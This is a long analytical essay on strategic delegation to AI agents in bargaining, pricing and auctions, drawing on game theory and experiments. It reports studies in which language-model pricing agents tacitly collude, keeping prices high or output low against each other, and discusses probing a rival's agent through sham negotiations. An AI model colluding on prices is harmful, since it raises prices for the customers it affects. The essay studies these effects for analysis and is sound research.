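Developers and users often want a person to be able to correct an AI agent while it works. If the other side knows about this control, it has a reason to hold out.

In the van sale, suppose the seller ignores the buyer's $13,000 limit and insists on $15,000. The agent refuses and tells the buyer that the talks have stalled. She gains $5,000 if she raises the limit to $15,000 and gets no van otherwise. She will raise it unless doing so costs her more than $5,000, and with an AI agent it may take only one message.

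Holding out can be the seller's better choice even if he isn't sure the buyer will raise her limit. He earns $3,000 if he accepts $13,000. If he holds out, he earns $5,000 if she raises the limit and nothing if she doesn't, so holding out is better for him whenever he thinks she is more than 60% likely to raise it. A buyer who is known to read every message therefore has almost no commitment, while one who is asleep, or who has thousands of agents at work and checks few of them, may have a lot.

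Delay can also preserve some commitment. In Bester and Sákovics, *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, a seller can bargain with a buyer directly or through an intermediary, who can interrupt the talks to renegotiate his own contract. The interruption takes time, so part of the commitment survives. If the players are patient enough, the seller always gains by delegating. For AI agents, the delay might come from reaching a manager, since changing the instructions takes hardly any time.

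The kind of control matters as well as its speed. If the buyer can stop her agent but not change its instructions, and stopping it ends the talks for good, the seller still has to choose between $13,000 and no sale, so this control doesn't weaken her commitment. Usually, though, she could stop the agent and then phone the seller herself or send a second agent with a higher limit, so the power to stop the agent works like the power to change its instructions. Requiring her to approve every purchase doesn't help the seller, as long as she can only reject what the agent has agreed to.

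To commit fully, the buyer would have to give up every way of agreeing to a higher price, so she could lose deals worth making. Suppose some sellers need at least $16,000. Faithful agents would settle with such a seller on $18,000, leaving the buyer $2,000 better off, while a rigid limit would lose her the deal. With the other sellers, the limit earns her an extra $2,000. The limit therefore benefits her on average only if fewer than half of the sellers need $16,000. If she were willing to lift it for sellers who really need more, every seller would say that he does. Full commitment would also prevent her from correcting an agent that had misunderstood the offer or her own needs.

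### What the other side can find out about an AI agent

A seller who wants to know whether the buyer's limit is real could start by finding out which model her agent uses. The agent can name its model, but the buyer may have told it what to answer. The company that runs the model could confirm which one it is with a digital signature, which lets the recipient check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The seller could then try the model himself to see how it usually bargains, but he still wouldn't know what this buyer had told it to do. The company's published rules might exclude some instructions, but he couldn't tell from them which permitted ones she chose.

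The buyer could show the seller her agent's instructions, but he would have to trust that the agent is using them and that she will not change them afterwards. She can partly address this by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text, at the start. Changing the text would change the code, so the seller can later check that he is reading the same instructions. The hash does not show that the agent follows them, or that she has not given it other instructions as well.

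Some processors can provide stronger evidence through remote attestation. The processor loads a program into a protected area, computes a hash of it and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer has certified. If the hash covers the model, the instructions and the software that handles messages, the seller can check that this exact configuration is running. If he can also inspect the software, he can check that it accepts no new instructions until the talks end. He still has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's security.

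Attestation leaves two gaps even when it works perfectly. First, it shows what instructions the model received but not how the model will act on them. A language model told never to pay more than $13,000 may still agree to a higher price under pressure. Second, it binds only the agent, so the buyer can still telephone the seller and offer more. To close that second gap, she would need something like the bet in Schelling's house example, which would make her pay a penalty if she bought the van for more than $13,000, whether through the agent or not.

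The agent's past behaviour is also evidence, and its refusals are the most informative part. An agent that has walked away from profitable deals has given up money, which a principal who only wants to look tough would rather not do. But a record is useful only if the agent keeps a lasting identity, because a buyer whose agent has a reputation for giving in can start again under a new name. Even under the old name, the record shows how the agent behaved with earlier instructions, which the buyer may have since replaced.

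The seller can also probe the agent, for example by offering $14,000. An early refusal is weak evidence, because a faithful agent has good reason to refuse at first in the hope of a better price. Asking the agent directly is no better, because negotiating agents in the earlier experiment said their flexible preferences were fixed. To get better evidence, the seller has to see whether the agent still refuses when the only alternative is no sale, which puts the deal at risk.

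If the agent talks to anyone who contacts it, he could avoid this risk by opening many practice negotiations under other names, which would be much harder with a human negotiator. If the agent gives way in 20% of negotiations, he has an 89% chance of seeing this at least once in ten independent trials. The buyer could limit the number of conversations or have her agent demand a deposit before it bargains.

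### Claiming to be tough and proving it

If agents can't prove how they are configured, a faithful agent can make the same claims as a tough one. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an experiment in which people made false claims that were similarly hard to check. One player could decide how to share a sum with a second player, or leave the decision to a third. The second player could reject the offer but could not check who had made it. A significant number of players made the decision themselves and claimed to have delegated it. They did this to shift blame to the third player rather than to sound tough.

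Suppose every van buyer claims to have a fixed limit of $13,000, but only 10% have one. A seller who accepts $13,000 earns $3,000. One who holds out for $15,000 earns $5,000 from nine buyers in ten, or $4,500 on average, so he ignores the claims. Buyers with real limits then get no van, while the bluffers pay $15,000 and gain $5,000 each.

If more than 40% of the limits were real, the seller would give in to everyone, so bluffers would also pay $13,000 without needing a distorted agent. If some sellers held out anyway, bluffing would be strictly better, because a bluffer could still buy the van and a buyer with a real limit couldn't. Buyers would therefore tend to drop their real limits until sellers stopped believing anyone who claimed to have one. The tough delegate in Koçkesen and Ok's game avoids this only because the proposer always gives in.

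This favours faithful agents, though not necessarily honest ones. The result changes if a buyer can prove that her limit is real and that nobody, including her, can lift it. She then pays $13,000 however many other buyers are bluffing. Sellers can also assume that any buyer who offers no proof is bluffing, and hold out for a higher price.

A principal may therefore want to make her agent easier to inspect. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* finds a similar incentive when two sides take turns making offers and see each other's offers imperfectly. Each side does better when the other sees her offers more precisely, and when she sees the other's less precisely. Like the van buyer, the owner of a soft pricing agent benefits from making it easy to inspect, because her rival will raise its price only if it knows that her agent is soft.

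The seller has the opposite interest. If he learns that the limit is real, his best choice is to accept $13,000. He might do better by refusing to look at any proof and making sure the buyer knows it, like the agent in DiGiovanni's model that closes its channel before the other side can commit. If the buyer believes he will never look, she gains nothing from a real limit and risks losing the van, so she should send a faithful agent. But she has to believe his refusal, and a seller who could still check at the last moment would want to do so before giving up a $3,000 gain.

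## Do users gain by misinforming or slowing down their own learning algorithms?

Many pricing and bidding agents are algorithms that learn by trial and error what to charge or bid, using a few figures the firm enters, such as its unit cost or the value of a sale. The firm can distort the agent by entering a false figure or by changing how the algorithm learns. Rivals usually can't see either change. A hidden distortion can still be profitable, despite the earlier reasoning about hidden configurations, because learning algorithms adapt to what other agents do.

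### Agents that minimise regret

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies principals, called users, whose agents repeatedly play the same game against each other. Each agent minimises regret, the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned by always taking the single action that turned out best. If an agent averaged $380 a round and producing 22 units every time would have averaged $400, its regret is $20 a round. A regret-minimising algorithm brings average regret toward zero over time, whatever the other side does. One common method, multiplicative weights, gives every action a weight and picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. After each round, it raises the weights of actions that would have done well.

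The algorithm calculates which actions would have done well from the payoffs its user entered. Choosing what to enter is therefore a delegation game. Each user reports payoffs once to her own agent, the agents play for a long time, and she receives the average of her true payoffs.

A user may gain by misreporting her payoffs to her agent, even though an honest report would leave the agent with almost no regret about her true payoffs. Low regret means only that the agent did well against what the rival's agent actually did. If her agent had behaved differently, the rival's agent would have learned to do something else.

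### How a rival adapts to a setting it never sees

In Kolumbus and Nisan's example of quantity competition, the price is 1 minus total output and each firm's unit cost is 1/2. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each earns 1/36. If only one firm misreports its cost, as 3/8, it earns 1/32. In equilibrium, both report a cost of 2/5 and each earns 1/50.

These are the results of the earlier quantity example in smaller units. Multiplying the three profits by 14,400 gives $400, $450 and $288, and the two false reports correspond to understating cost by $15 and $12. So distortion is worth as much here as when each agent knew the other's configuration.

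To see why, suppose each agent follows a simple learning rule and produces whatever would have been most profitable against its rival's output in the previous round. Both firms start at 20 units, and then firm 1's owner secretly understates cost by $12.

| Round | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's true profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20 | 20 | $400 |
| 1 | 26 | 20 | $364 |
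| 2 | 26 | 17 | $442 |
| 3 | 27.5 | 17 | $426 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 16.25 | $447 |
| Eventually | 28 | 16 | $448 |

In round 1 the owner loses $36, just as she did when the rival couldn't see the distortion. From round 2 she gains, because firm 2's agent has worked out firm 1's higher output from the market price alone and cut its own. Regret-minimising algorithms adjust more gradually, but Kolumbus and Nisan show that they reach the same result.

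Learning also weakens the temptation to secretly go back to a faithful agent. If firm 1's owner corrects the cost figure once outputs have settled at 28 and 16, her agent cuts production to 22 and earns $484 in the next round. Firm 2's agent then raises its output to 19, which cuts firm 1's profit to $418. Profits drift back to $400, so a patient owner keeps the false figure even though she is free to change it.

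### When both users misreport

Both owners in the quantity example lose when both misreport. But a firm with much lower costs may drive the other out of the market by misreporting. Suppose firm 2's unit cost is $65 instead of $40. With honest reports, firm 1 earns about $803 and firm 2 about $11. If firm 1 tells its agent that its cost is $30 instead of $40, the agent produces 35 units, the price falls to $65 and firm 2's agent learns to produce nothing. Firm 1 then earns $875, and firm 2 has no profitable way to return.

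Kolumbus and Nisan find only two cases of this kind of competition in which honest reporting by both firms is an equilibrium. In one, at least one firm produces nothing when both are honest. In the other, both firms have zero costs, which they can't understate because the model doesn't allow negative reports.

Misreporting can also help both users. In another of their examples, one action is always best for the first user. These are her true payoffs:

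| | Second agent plays left | Second agent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| First agent plays top | 1 | 3 |
| First agent plays bottom | 2 | 4 |

Bottom always earns the first user 1 more than top, so if she reports her true payoffs, her agent learns to play bottom. The second agent does better with left against bottom and with right against top, so it learns to play left, and the first user gets 2. She would rather it played right. If she tells her agent that she gets 5 when the agents play top and left, her agent starts to play top half the time. The second agent then learns to play right three-quarters of the time, which raises her true average payoff to 3. If both users misreport, they can approach payoffs of 3 and 4, which is better for both than if they had both been honest.

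The logic is the same as in Schelling's game, where Row gained from a delegate willing to make a reply that would hurt Row. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a user with an action that is best whatever the other player does gains by misreporting to their agent whenever moving first would change the outcome, as long as the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports.

Their third class consists of games like matching pennies, in which one side wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In their example, honest reports give the two users average payoffs of 1/5 and 1/3. The first can raise hers to 1/3 by understating what one kind of match is worth to her. But when both choose their reports strategically, the equilibrium payoffs are again 1/5 and 1/3. They prove that strategic and honest reporting give the same payoffs in every game of this class where each side has two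 actions.

| First user's average payoff | Both honest | Only she misreports | Both misreport, in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action is always best for her | 2 | 3 | close to 3 |
| Quantity competition | $400 | $450 | $288 |
| Matching game | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

In all three examples, universal honesty is unstable. But only in quantity competition do both users end up worse off.

### Which auctions reward an honest report

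In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A person bidding for herself can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to her. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so she should bid less than the item is worth to her. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that the reverse holds for users who have learning agents bid for them. These users can gain by misreporting the item's value to their agents in a second-price auction, but should report it truthfully in a first-price auction.

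Suppose a website sells the same advertising slot thousands of times by second-price auction, and the slot is worth $0.40 to one advertiser and $0.50 to another. If both report their values honestly to their bidding agents, the first advertiser's agent almost always loses. If she reports $1 instead, her agent soon learns to bid above $0.50 and wins nearly every auction. In the simulations, the average price was only about $0.27, so she gains about 13 cents per auction, whereas she would lose 10 cents at a price of $0.50.

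The price is low because the rival's agent has stopped learning. Once it loses every auction, all its bids earn nothing, so it gets no evidence that bidding $0.50 is better than bidding $0.10. Its bids stay spread out below $0.50. The advertiser who values the slot less therefore wins it at a low price.

Exaggerating becomes risky if the rival does it too. An advertiser who reports a very high value pays, on average, about half of what the rival reported. If her true value is $0.40, she loses money when the rival reports more than $0.80.

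Under first-price rules, both agents learn to bid close to the lower of the two reported values. The user with the higher report wins and pays about that much, which is what people bidding for themselves would pay in a second-price auction. Honest reporting is therefore best. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for the broad class of algorithms that rarely repeat bids that have done badly, provided the pattern of bids settles down. Whether honesty is best depends on the kind of agent as well as the auction. Dube notes that honesty is best under second-price rules when a proxy simply bids the value its user reports.

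Advertisers also gain by misreporting their values to their learning algorithms when a first-price auction sells two slots at once and the lower slot gets half as many clicks. If both value a click at $1, then in equilibrium one reports as high a value as possible and the other reports about $0.54. Together they keep 89% of the value of the slots, leaving the platform 11%, compared with 31% when both are honest. Each advertiser would prefer to be the one who exaggerates, but both lose money if both do, so this is another game of chicken.

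The agents' relative learning speeds also matter. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) studies second-price auctions between agents that use multiplicative weights. The losing agent's average bid stays below its value however long the auctions continue, unless it learns strictly faster than the winning agent, in which case its bids rise to its value. The advertiser who exaggerated would then pay $0.50 for a slot worth $0.40 to her. The seller can also prevent this persistent underbidding by adding a little randomness to who wins, which keeps giving the losing agent useful feedback.

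### Choosing how fast to learn

*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* asks what happens when firms enter true figures and choose only their algorithms' learning rates. Each of two firms can charge a high or a low price, with these profits (firm 1's first):

| | Firm 2 charges the high price | Firm 2 charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 charges the high price | 8, 8 | −3, 9 |
| Firm 1 charges the low price | 9, −3 | −1, −1 |

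The low price earns a firm more whatever its rival does. Each algorithm begins by charging the high price with 90% probability and gradually shifts toward the low one. The more it would gain from the low price, the faster it shifts, and the learning rate multiplies this speed. Both algorithms always end up at the low price, so the firms can influence only how they get there.

Learning as fast as possible may not be best for a firm, even though the low price is always more profitable. Switching to the low price raises a firm's profit by 1 when its rival's price is high and by 2 when its rival's price is low, so the prices are strategic complements. When firm 1's algorithm shifts toward the low price, firm 2 gains more from doing the same, so its algorithm shifts faster. This ends the period of high prices sooner.

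*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* reports that if firm 2's learning rate is 1, firm 1's best rate is about 0.91. Slowing down from 1 to 0.91 raises firm 1's profit by less than 0.1%. But firm 2 then has reason to slow down too, and the two firms' best responses meet at a rate of about 0.48. At that rate, the algorithms take about twice as long to reach the low price as at a rate of 1, and each firm's average profit, with later profits counting for less, is about 4.3 instead of 2.5.

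The paper proves two general results about such markets:

- Under strategic substitutes, a firm always earns more by learning faster. If the −3 in the table were −1.5, for example, charging the low price would gain a firm less against a low price than against a high one, so a faster algorithm would slow its rival's shift. No equilibrium exists unless there is a maximum rate, in which case both firms choose it.
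- Under strategic complements, there can be an equilibrium in which both firms choose moderate rates. This requires suitable starting prices, and a low-price firm must lose enough when its rival cuts its price too. The equilibrium rate is proportional to how heavily the firms discount the future, so more patient firms choose slower algorithms.

A slow algorithm still has its owner's profit as its objective, so it isn't a distorted agent in the sense used so far. But it can benefit her as a softer agent would, by keeping the rival's price high. A rule requiring every pricing agent to pursue its owner's true profit would still allow this strategy.

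Regulators might ask whether choosing a slow algorithm counts as collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes treating a pair of settings as explicit collusion if the pair raises both firms' profits but the settings are not best responses to each other. By that test, two firms that both choose 0.48 are not explicitly colluding, even though their customers face high prices for longer.

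*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) simulates firms that choose both a pretrained pricing policy to start from and a rule for adapting it over a limited number of rounds. When the firms' costs are equal, each type of algorithm it tests, including language models, has at least one equilibrium with collusive prices. Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, leads to less collusion when there are fewer rounds, and much less when the firms' costs differ.

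### Do agents built on language models fit these models?

The theory assumes that each user configures her agent once and that the agents then use fixed learning rules to play the same game for a very long time. Advertising auctions come close to meeting these assumptions. At one auction per second, the 50,000 auctions in one of Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations would take about 14 hours.

Other markets may move too slowly for learning algorithms to settle. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper firm gets all the customers. Algorithms that learn only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. A firm that changes its price every hour would need more than 11 years for 100,000 rounds. Algorithms that also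 use the rival's price were much faster, settling within 10,000 rounds when two of them competed.

Many negotiations happen only once, so the seller's agent in the van sale would have no earlier rounds to learn from. Even in repeated bargaining, the theory may not give a clear prediction. Kolumbus and Nisan chose games in which regret-minimising agents can settle on only one long-run pattern of play. They prove that some regret-minimising algorithms never settle when several patterns are possible, as in the game of chicken.

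Language models may adapt to what a rival does, even though they do not follow a fixed learning rule. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* that older models often had low regret in repeated games, though GPT-4 failed in some simple cases. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives conditions under which language-model agents that infer a rival's strategy from its past moves eventually reach an equilibrium of the repeated game. A hidden distortion could therefore affect language-model agents too. But repeated games have many equilibria, including collusive ones, so the rival's agent might not back off in response.

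A language-model agent's response also depends on the information it receives. Bichler and colleagues gave some agents the full price history, including the rival's prices, and asked for a new price every round. These agents kept prices high when they played each other. They mentioned ideas such as avoiding a price war in 94% of their notes to themselves, and sometimes passed up a profitable price cut because they expected the rival to respond. Other agents saw only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 rounds. When these agents played each other, prices fell close to the competitive level. A user who misinforms her own agent may not know which kind of agent her rival has.

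A user might gain more by replacing a slow algorithm than by misinforming it. Language model agents that saw only summaries earned 71–72% of total profits over 2,000 rounds against four standard algorithms, mainly by undercutting them before the algorithms had settled. But one algorithm that used its rival's prices earned 71% of the profits against a language model agent with the full price history.

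*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, in quantity competition. Against a program that always made its best response to the previous round, GPT-4 settled at the equilibrium output in all three runs. Two GPT-4 agents playing each other, however, held output well below that level, sometimes at about half of it. Misreporting would be less attractive against a rival that cooperates in this way because, as with colluding managers, it could end the cooperation.

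A language-model agent may make misreporting unnecessary. Kolumbus and Nisan's users gain from it because they foresee that the rival will adapt, and their agents cannot. An agent that can plan ahead could be told the true cost and still produce as much as a Stackelberg leader, because it would expect a learning rival to cut back. Its user would earn as much as with the best false report. Misreporting in these models therefore makes up for an agent's lack of foresight, and gives little reason to think that a faithful agent with foresight would lose. If both agents plan ahead, though, neither can count on the other to cut back as a simple learning algorithm would.

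## Have people and firms delegated as the theory predicts?

Economists tested the theory on people long before anyone could delegate to a language model. In a laboratory, they can show every player the contracts and observe whether principals choose agents whose goals differ from their own, and whether rivals back down. Executive pay records show what real firms choose, but firms differ in many other ways, so it is harder to establish why they chose it.

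### Owners and managers in the laboratory

Huck and colleagues ran their version of the quantity game with 72 students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Its outputs and profits match those in the earlier example. Each market had two owners and two managers. At the start of each of 15 "years", each owner chose between a plain contract, which paid her manager a share of profit, and a bonus contract, which also rewarded sales. All four players saw both contracts, and each manager then chose an output of 16, 20, 24 or 28 units. If managers do what their contracts reward, an owner earns more with the bonus contract than with the plain one, whichever her rival chooses.

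Owners chose the bonus only 20% of the time. The share was 18% when the same two firms met throughout. When firms met a new rival each year, it was 27% if managers chose output once a year and 16% if they chose it four times a year. In this last version, every owner chose the plain contract in each of the final five years.

The managers' average outputs explain why:

| | Theory | Same rival throughout | New rival each year, four choices | New rival each year, one choice |
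|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both contracts plain, each manager | 20 | 18.7 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
| One of each, manager with plain contract | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |
| One of each, manager with bonus | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
| Both contracts with bonus, each manager | 24 | 24.6 | 24.1 | 25.4 |

In theory, a manager on a plain contract should have cut output sharply when the rival manager had a bonus. In the last version, managers cut it by half a unit instead of four, and in the other two they raised it. Owners therefore earned less by offering a bonus. At the average outputs in the last version, an owner whose rival used a plain contract earned about 376 points with a plain contract and 345 with a bonus. If the rival used a bonus, she earned about 270 with a plain contract and 236 with a bonus, though the 236 figure rests on only three cases.

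Premise 4, that the other side adapts in a way that helps the principal, failed here. Ordinary cooperation between owners explains only part of the result, because in prisoner's dilemma experiments with changing partners, cooperation is usually much rarer than this and fades with time. Huck and colleagues conclude that owners may have been maximising their own income, given how managers behaved. They attribute the managers' behaviour to a dislike of earning less than the other side, and suggest that the theory might predict better for firms with different costs, where some inequality is unavoidable. Another possible reason, in the versions with four choices a year, is that a bonus contract may have ended the mild collusion that occurred when both managers had plain contracts and held output below 20 units.

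Punishing a tough rival also required little sacrifice. In the last version, a plain-contract manager facing a tough manager who produced 26.3 units would have earned his firm about 283 points by producing 16. He produced 20.6 instead, which reduced his own firm's earnings by about 13 points and the rival's by about 121.

These managers were not faithful agents in the sense used here, because they gave up profit rather than back down, even though their contracts rewarded only profit. The profit-only contract did well in this experiment partly because the managers had goals of their own. An owner whose agent cared only about her profit would not have had that protection.

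### A finer choice of contracts

Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, found much more distortion. In their experiment with 180 participants at Tilburg University, each principal chose a weight from 0 to 2 that set her agent's incentives. At 1, the agent earned whatever his principal earned. Above 1, he lost money when the rival principal did well, which made him tougher, and below 1 he gained from the rival's success. A principal kept the same agent and weight for three rounds, and the pair met a randomly drawn rival pair in each round. Everyone saw both weights. Half of the ten sessions used a game of strategic substitutes, where principals should want tougher agents, and half used strategic complements, where they should want softer ones.

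| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted weight | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Average weight chosen | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| Choices tougher than faithful | 74% | 60% |
| Principal's payoff predicted if all agents are faithful | 73.5 | 44.4 |
| Principal's payoff predicted with the predicted weights | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Principal's average payoff in the experiment | 64.5 | 44.6 |

In the game with substitutes, principals behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts and ended up in the predicted dilemma, with payoffs 12% below what faithful agents should have earned them. In the game with complements, principals mostly chose tougher agents, although softer ones should have served them better. They still chose less tough agents than principals did in the game with substitutes.

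Potters and Yang attribute the failure with complements to the agents, who cooperated more than their incentives justified. A principal whose agent is too soft may want to make him tougher. Given how agents actually behaved, the equilibrium weight in this game would have been about 1.10, which is slightly tough. But a principal who makes her agent tougher for this reason is correcting his behavior rather than using him to change what the rival does.

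Some principals may also have wanted to beat the other side, even though the experimenters paid them only for their own earnings. That would explain why toughness was popular in both games, and why the most common weight with substitutes was 2, the toughest available. The equilibrium weight there, given how the agents behaved, was only about 1.16.

Toughness may have survived in Tilburg and not in Berlin for two reasons. Agents in a weak position punished tough rivals in both places, but Potters and Yang find that those in Tilburg didn't punish enough to make toughness clearly a mistake. The Tilburg principals could also choose mild distortions, whereas the Berlin owners had to choose the full bonus or none. Potters and Yang mention a third experiment, by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues (2016), in which principals made their agents more aggressive by paying them less when competitors earned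 more.

### Bargaining through a delegate

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) studied the ultimatum game in *Strategic Delegation*. In this game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. Responders often refuse offers below 20% of the sum, and about half of proposers offer an even split.

Proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, whether they had to use one or chose to. Commitment can't explain this, because a proposer who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer is already committed. Huck and colleagues suggest that responders hesitated to punish a greedy proposer because a refusal would also have hurt the delegate. An AI agent has no wage to lose, so proposers who delegate to one may not get this advantage.

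People may also delegate to avoid blame. Potters and Yang describe an experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher (2011) in which principals escaped punishment for unfair offers by having a delegate make them. A principal could gain this way even if the other side didn't believe her delegate was tougher than she was.

Giving the responder a delegate tests premise 2, which requires the other side to learn the configuration. When proposers could not see the delegate's contract, the responder's share fell, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a low offer. Koçkesen and Ok found the opposite inference more plausible, that a responder who pays for a delegate must have given him a tough contract. Potters and Yang summarise the same experiment as showing that responders, too, can benefit from a delegate, presumably when proposers can see the contract.

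The hidden delegate is weak because anger makes a person's threat to refuse an insulting offer believable, and a hired delegate is less likely to feel insulted. A responder who sends a delegate may give up a commitment she already had. The same could happen to someone who tells an AI agent to get as much money as possible but not how much she minds being cheated. Her agent would be more willing than she is to accept a low offer, and it would not be faithful to her preferences.

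In more realistic bargaining, delegation can make talks fail more often. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, asked why real negotiations often break down when people who bargain face to face in laboratories nearly always reach efficient deals. They argued that real negotiations usually take place between agents. In their experiment, buyers and sellers had private information about what a deal was worth, and a principal could set a binding price limit before her agent negotiated. According to Haruvy and Roth (2022), in *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, talks failed 6% of the time face to face and about 15% when a principal had one chance to instruct an agent.

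The result matters for premise 5 because a principal gains only if better terms make up for lost deals. If the lost deals were as valuable as the rest, she would need to earn about 11% more on each completed deal to break even. She probably needs less than that, since talks are more likely to fail when there is little to share.

How principals paid their agents made little difference to how often talks failed. Some agents earned a commission, while others earned a fixed fee and so had no financial reason to care about the price. Principals compensated for the fixed fee by setting tighter limits, and those limits were the main cause of failed talks. This fits the theory, which predicts that rigid demands can make talks fail when nobody knows how much there is to divide. But a principal may set a tight limit because she distrusts her agent rather than to influence the other side.

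When principals could consult their agents four times during the talks, the side with an agent got an even larger share. This fits the commitment theory badly, because more chances to change the instructions should have weakened any commitment. But the consultations also let the principal learn from the negotiation and advise her agent, and that benefit may have outweighed any loss of commitment.

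### What real firms pay their managers for

Studies of executive pay test whether owners choose distorted agents when real profits are at stake. Potters and Yang report that Kedia (2006) sorted industries by whether firms' decisions were strategic substitutes or complements. Executives' pay depended less on profit and more on sales in industries with substitutes, as the theory predicts.

Bloomfield's *Compensation disclosures and the weaponization of executive pay* (2018) comes closer to testing the mechanism, because it uses a rule that made companies disclose how they pay their executives. If owners reward revenue in order to influence rivals, they should do so mainly when rivals can read the contract. They should also do it more in concentrated industries, where a few large firms sell most of the output and each has more to gain from a rival's retreat. Potters and Yang summarise the results:

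- In industries where firms compete on quantity, revenue-based pay was more common where the industry was more concentrated.
- This pattern appeared only after the disclosure rule came in.
- It did not appear in industries where firms compete on price.

This is the best evidence from real firms that visibility matters. Shareholders also read the disclosures, so the disclosure rule might have pushed boards toward pay measures that are easy to defend in public. Contracts from before the rule may also be harder for researchers to observe. But neither explanation easily explains why the change depended on concentration and on the kind of competition.

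Potters and Yang raise the more general problem that, in field data, pay may shape competition as well as respond to it. If revenue bonuses lead managers to expand, the bonuses may help create the kind of market that seems to explain them. Bloomfield also lacked reliable data on whether firms that compete on price pay managers to be less aggressive, so this half of the theory has little support from field or laboratory data.

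Market-share bonuses are another way to make managers compete more aggressively. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, found that the 2004 shareholder statements of General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch listed market share among the criteria for executive pay. General Motors described its targets as "very aggressive". By June 2005 its discounts averaged $7,032 per vehicle, compared with $4,022 at Toyota, and several carmakers were earning little or no operating profit. Ritz interprets this as a prisoner's dilemma, but calls the evidence suggestive and selective.

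The timing of these statements complicates the commitment explanation. General Motors' 2004 statement described targets for 2003, so rivals could read about them only after the year was over. A contract published late can influence rivals only if they expect the next one to be similar. General Motors gave them some reason to expect this, because it presented the targets as a continuation of earlier practice.

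Owners may reward market share for reasons unrelated to rivals' reactions. Today's customers may buy again, and a recession that hits every firm affects market share less than profit. Owners may also have other reasons to base pay on how a manager compares with competitors. *Organizational Design and the Intensity of Rivalry* (Vroom, 2006) cites Aggarwal and Samwick (1999) for evidence that firms use outside benchmarks in executive pay, and notes the standard explanation that a benchmark filters out luck common to the whole industry. The existence of such contracts therefore doesn't show that owners adopted them as commitments.

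A firm whose pay contract rewards aggressive competition may not compete aggressively. In Vroom's model, a company can run production and marketing as separate profit centres that negotiate an internal price. If that price is above the true cost, the marketing manager sells less, which offsets a contract that rewards him for hurting the rival. The combination can leave both firms with higher profits than if each had simply maximised profit, whereas someone who looked only at the pay contract would expect lower profits.

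### How much depends on delegates being human

Human delegates make these tests harder to interpret because they bring their own views to the job. Haruvy and Roth studied this with an online ultimatum game in which the agent had no financial stake. They recruited 40 participants for each of eight conditions. Some proposers dictated the offer, some only suggested one, and others set a maximum or a minimum. Agents treated a limit much like a suggestion, moving their offers toward it even when it left them free to offer something else. A principal who sets a limit therefore both constrains a human agent and shows him what she wants, and an experimenter can't easily separate the two effects.

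The responders in this experiment knew which kind of instruction the agent had received, but not its content. The lowest offer they would accept was statistically similar in every condition, so knowing that an agent was under orders did not by itself make them accept less.

Delegates also want to be hired again. Haruvy and Roth describe an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which one person, the principal, could either decide how much money to give a recipient or have an agent decide. Principals chose agents based on their past decisions, and agents earned a fee each time they were chosen. At first, recipients got about as much as they would have without agents. Over time, their share fell toward zero as principals switched to the agents who gave away the least. The recipients could not react, so nobody was using an agent to influence a rival. Competition for customers could make AI agents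 tougher in the same way, although an agent that gives away less because its principals want more money may be growing more faithful to them.

An AI agent may lack a human delegate's resentment, sympathy and career concerns, or it may have acquired something like them in training, from human writing or people's ratings of its answers. The argument about tougher agents depends most on the traits of the agent on the other side.

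In the human experiments, the theory predicted the rival's reaction least well. With substitutes in Tilburg, raising a principal's weight by 0.1 raised her own agent's move by about 0.14, close to the 0.12 that theory predicts near equilibrium. The rival agent lowered his move by only about 0.01, compared with a predicted drop of almost 0.04. If the rival in the quantity example cut output by only 30% as much as a faithful agent should, the best possible distortion would earn firm 1's owner less than $3 a round instead of $50.

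The evidence that principals often choose tougher agents is therefore stronger than the evidence that they profit from doing so. In Berlin, where toughness lost money, most owners avoided it. In Tilburg, principals kept choosing more toughness than the agents' behaviour justified, and the average weight hardly changed over 21 rounds. So faithful agents may be chosen less often simply because principals like tough ones. But the gains from toughness were small because the tough agents faced people who would rather lose a little money than give way. A tough agent should do considerably better against an agent that pursues only its principal's profit and so backs down whenever that is more profitable.

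## Do AI agents told to be tough get better results?

Since 2025, researchers have run hundreds of thousands of negotiations between AI agents. The results give some idea of whether AI agents yield to a tough opponent more readily than the students in Berlin and Tilburg did. But an agent can be made tough in more than one way, and the argument against faithful agents concerns only one of them.

A buyer could tell her agent to haggle hard. This changes its style: how it talks, where it opens and how slowly it concedes. She could pay for a stronger model, which changes its capability, or how well it pursues its goal. Or she could have it refuse prices that she would accept, which changes its objective. Only the last change makes it a distorted agent. An agent told to haggle hard may still buy the van for $14,000 if the seller won't go lower, just as she would.

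### A market for employees' belongings

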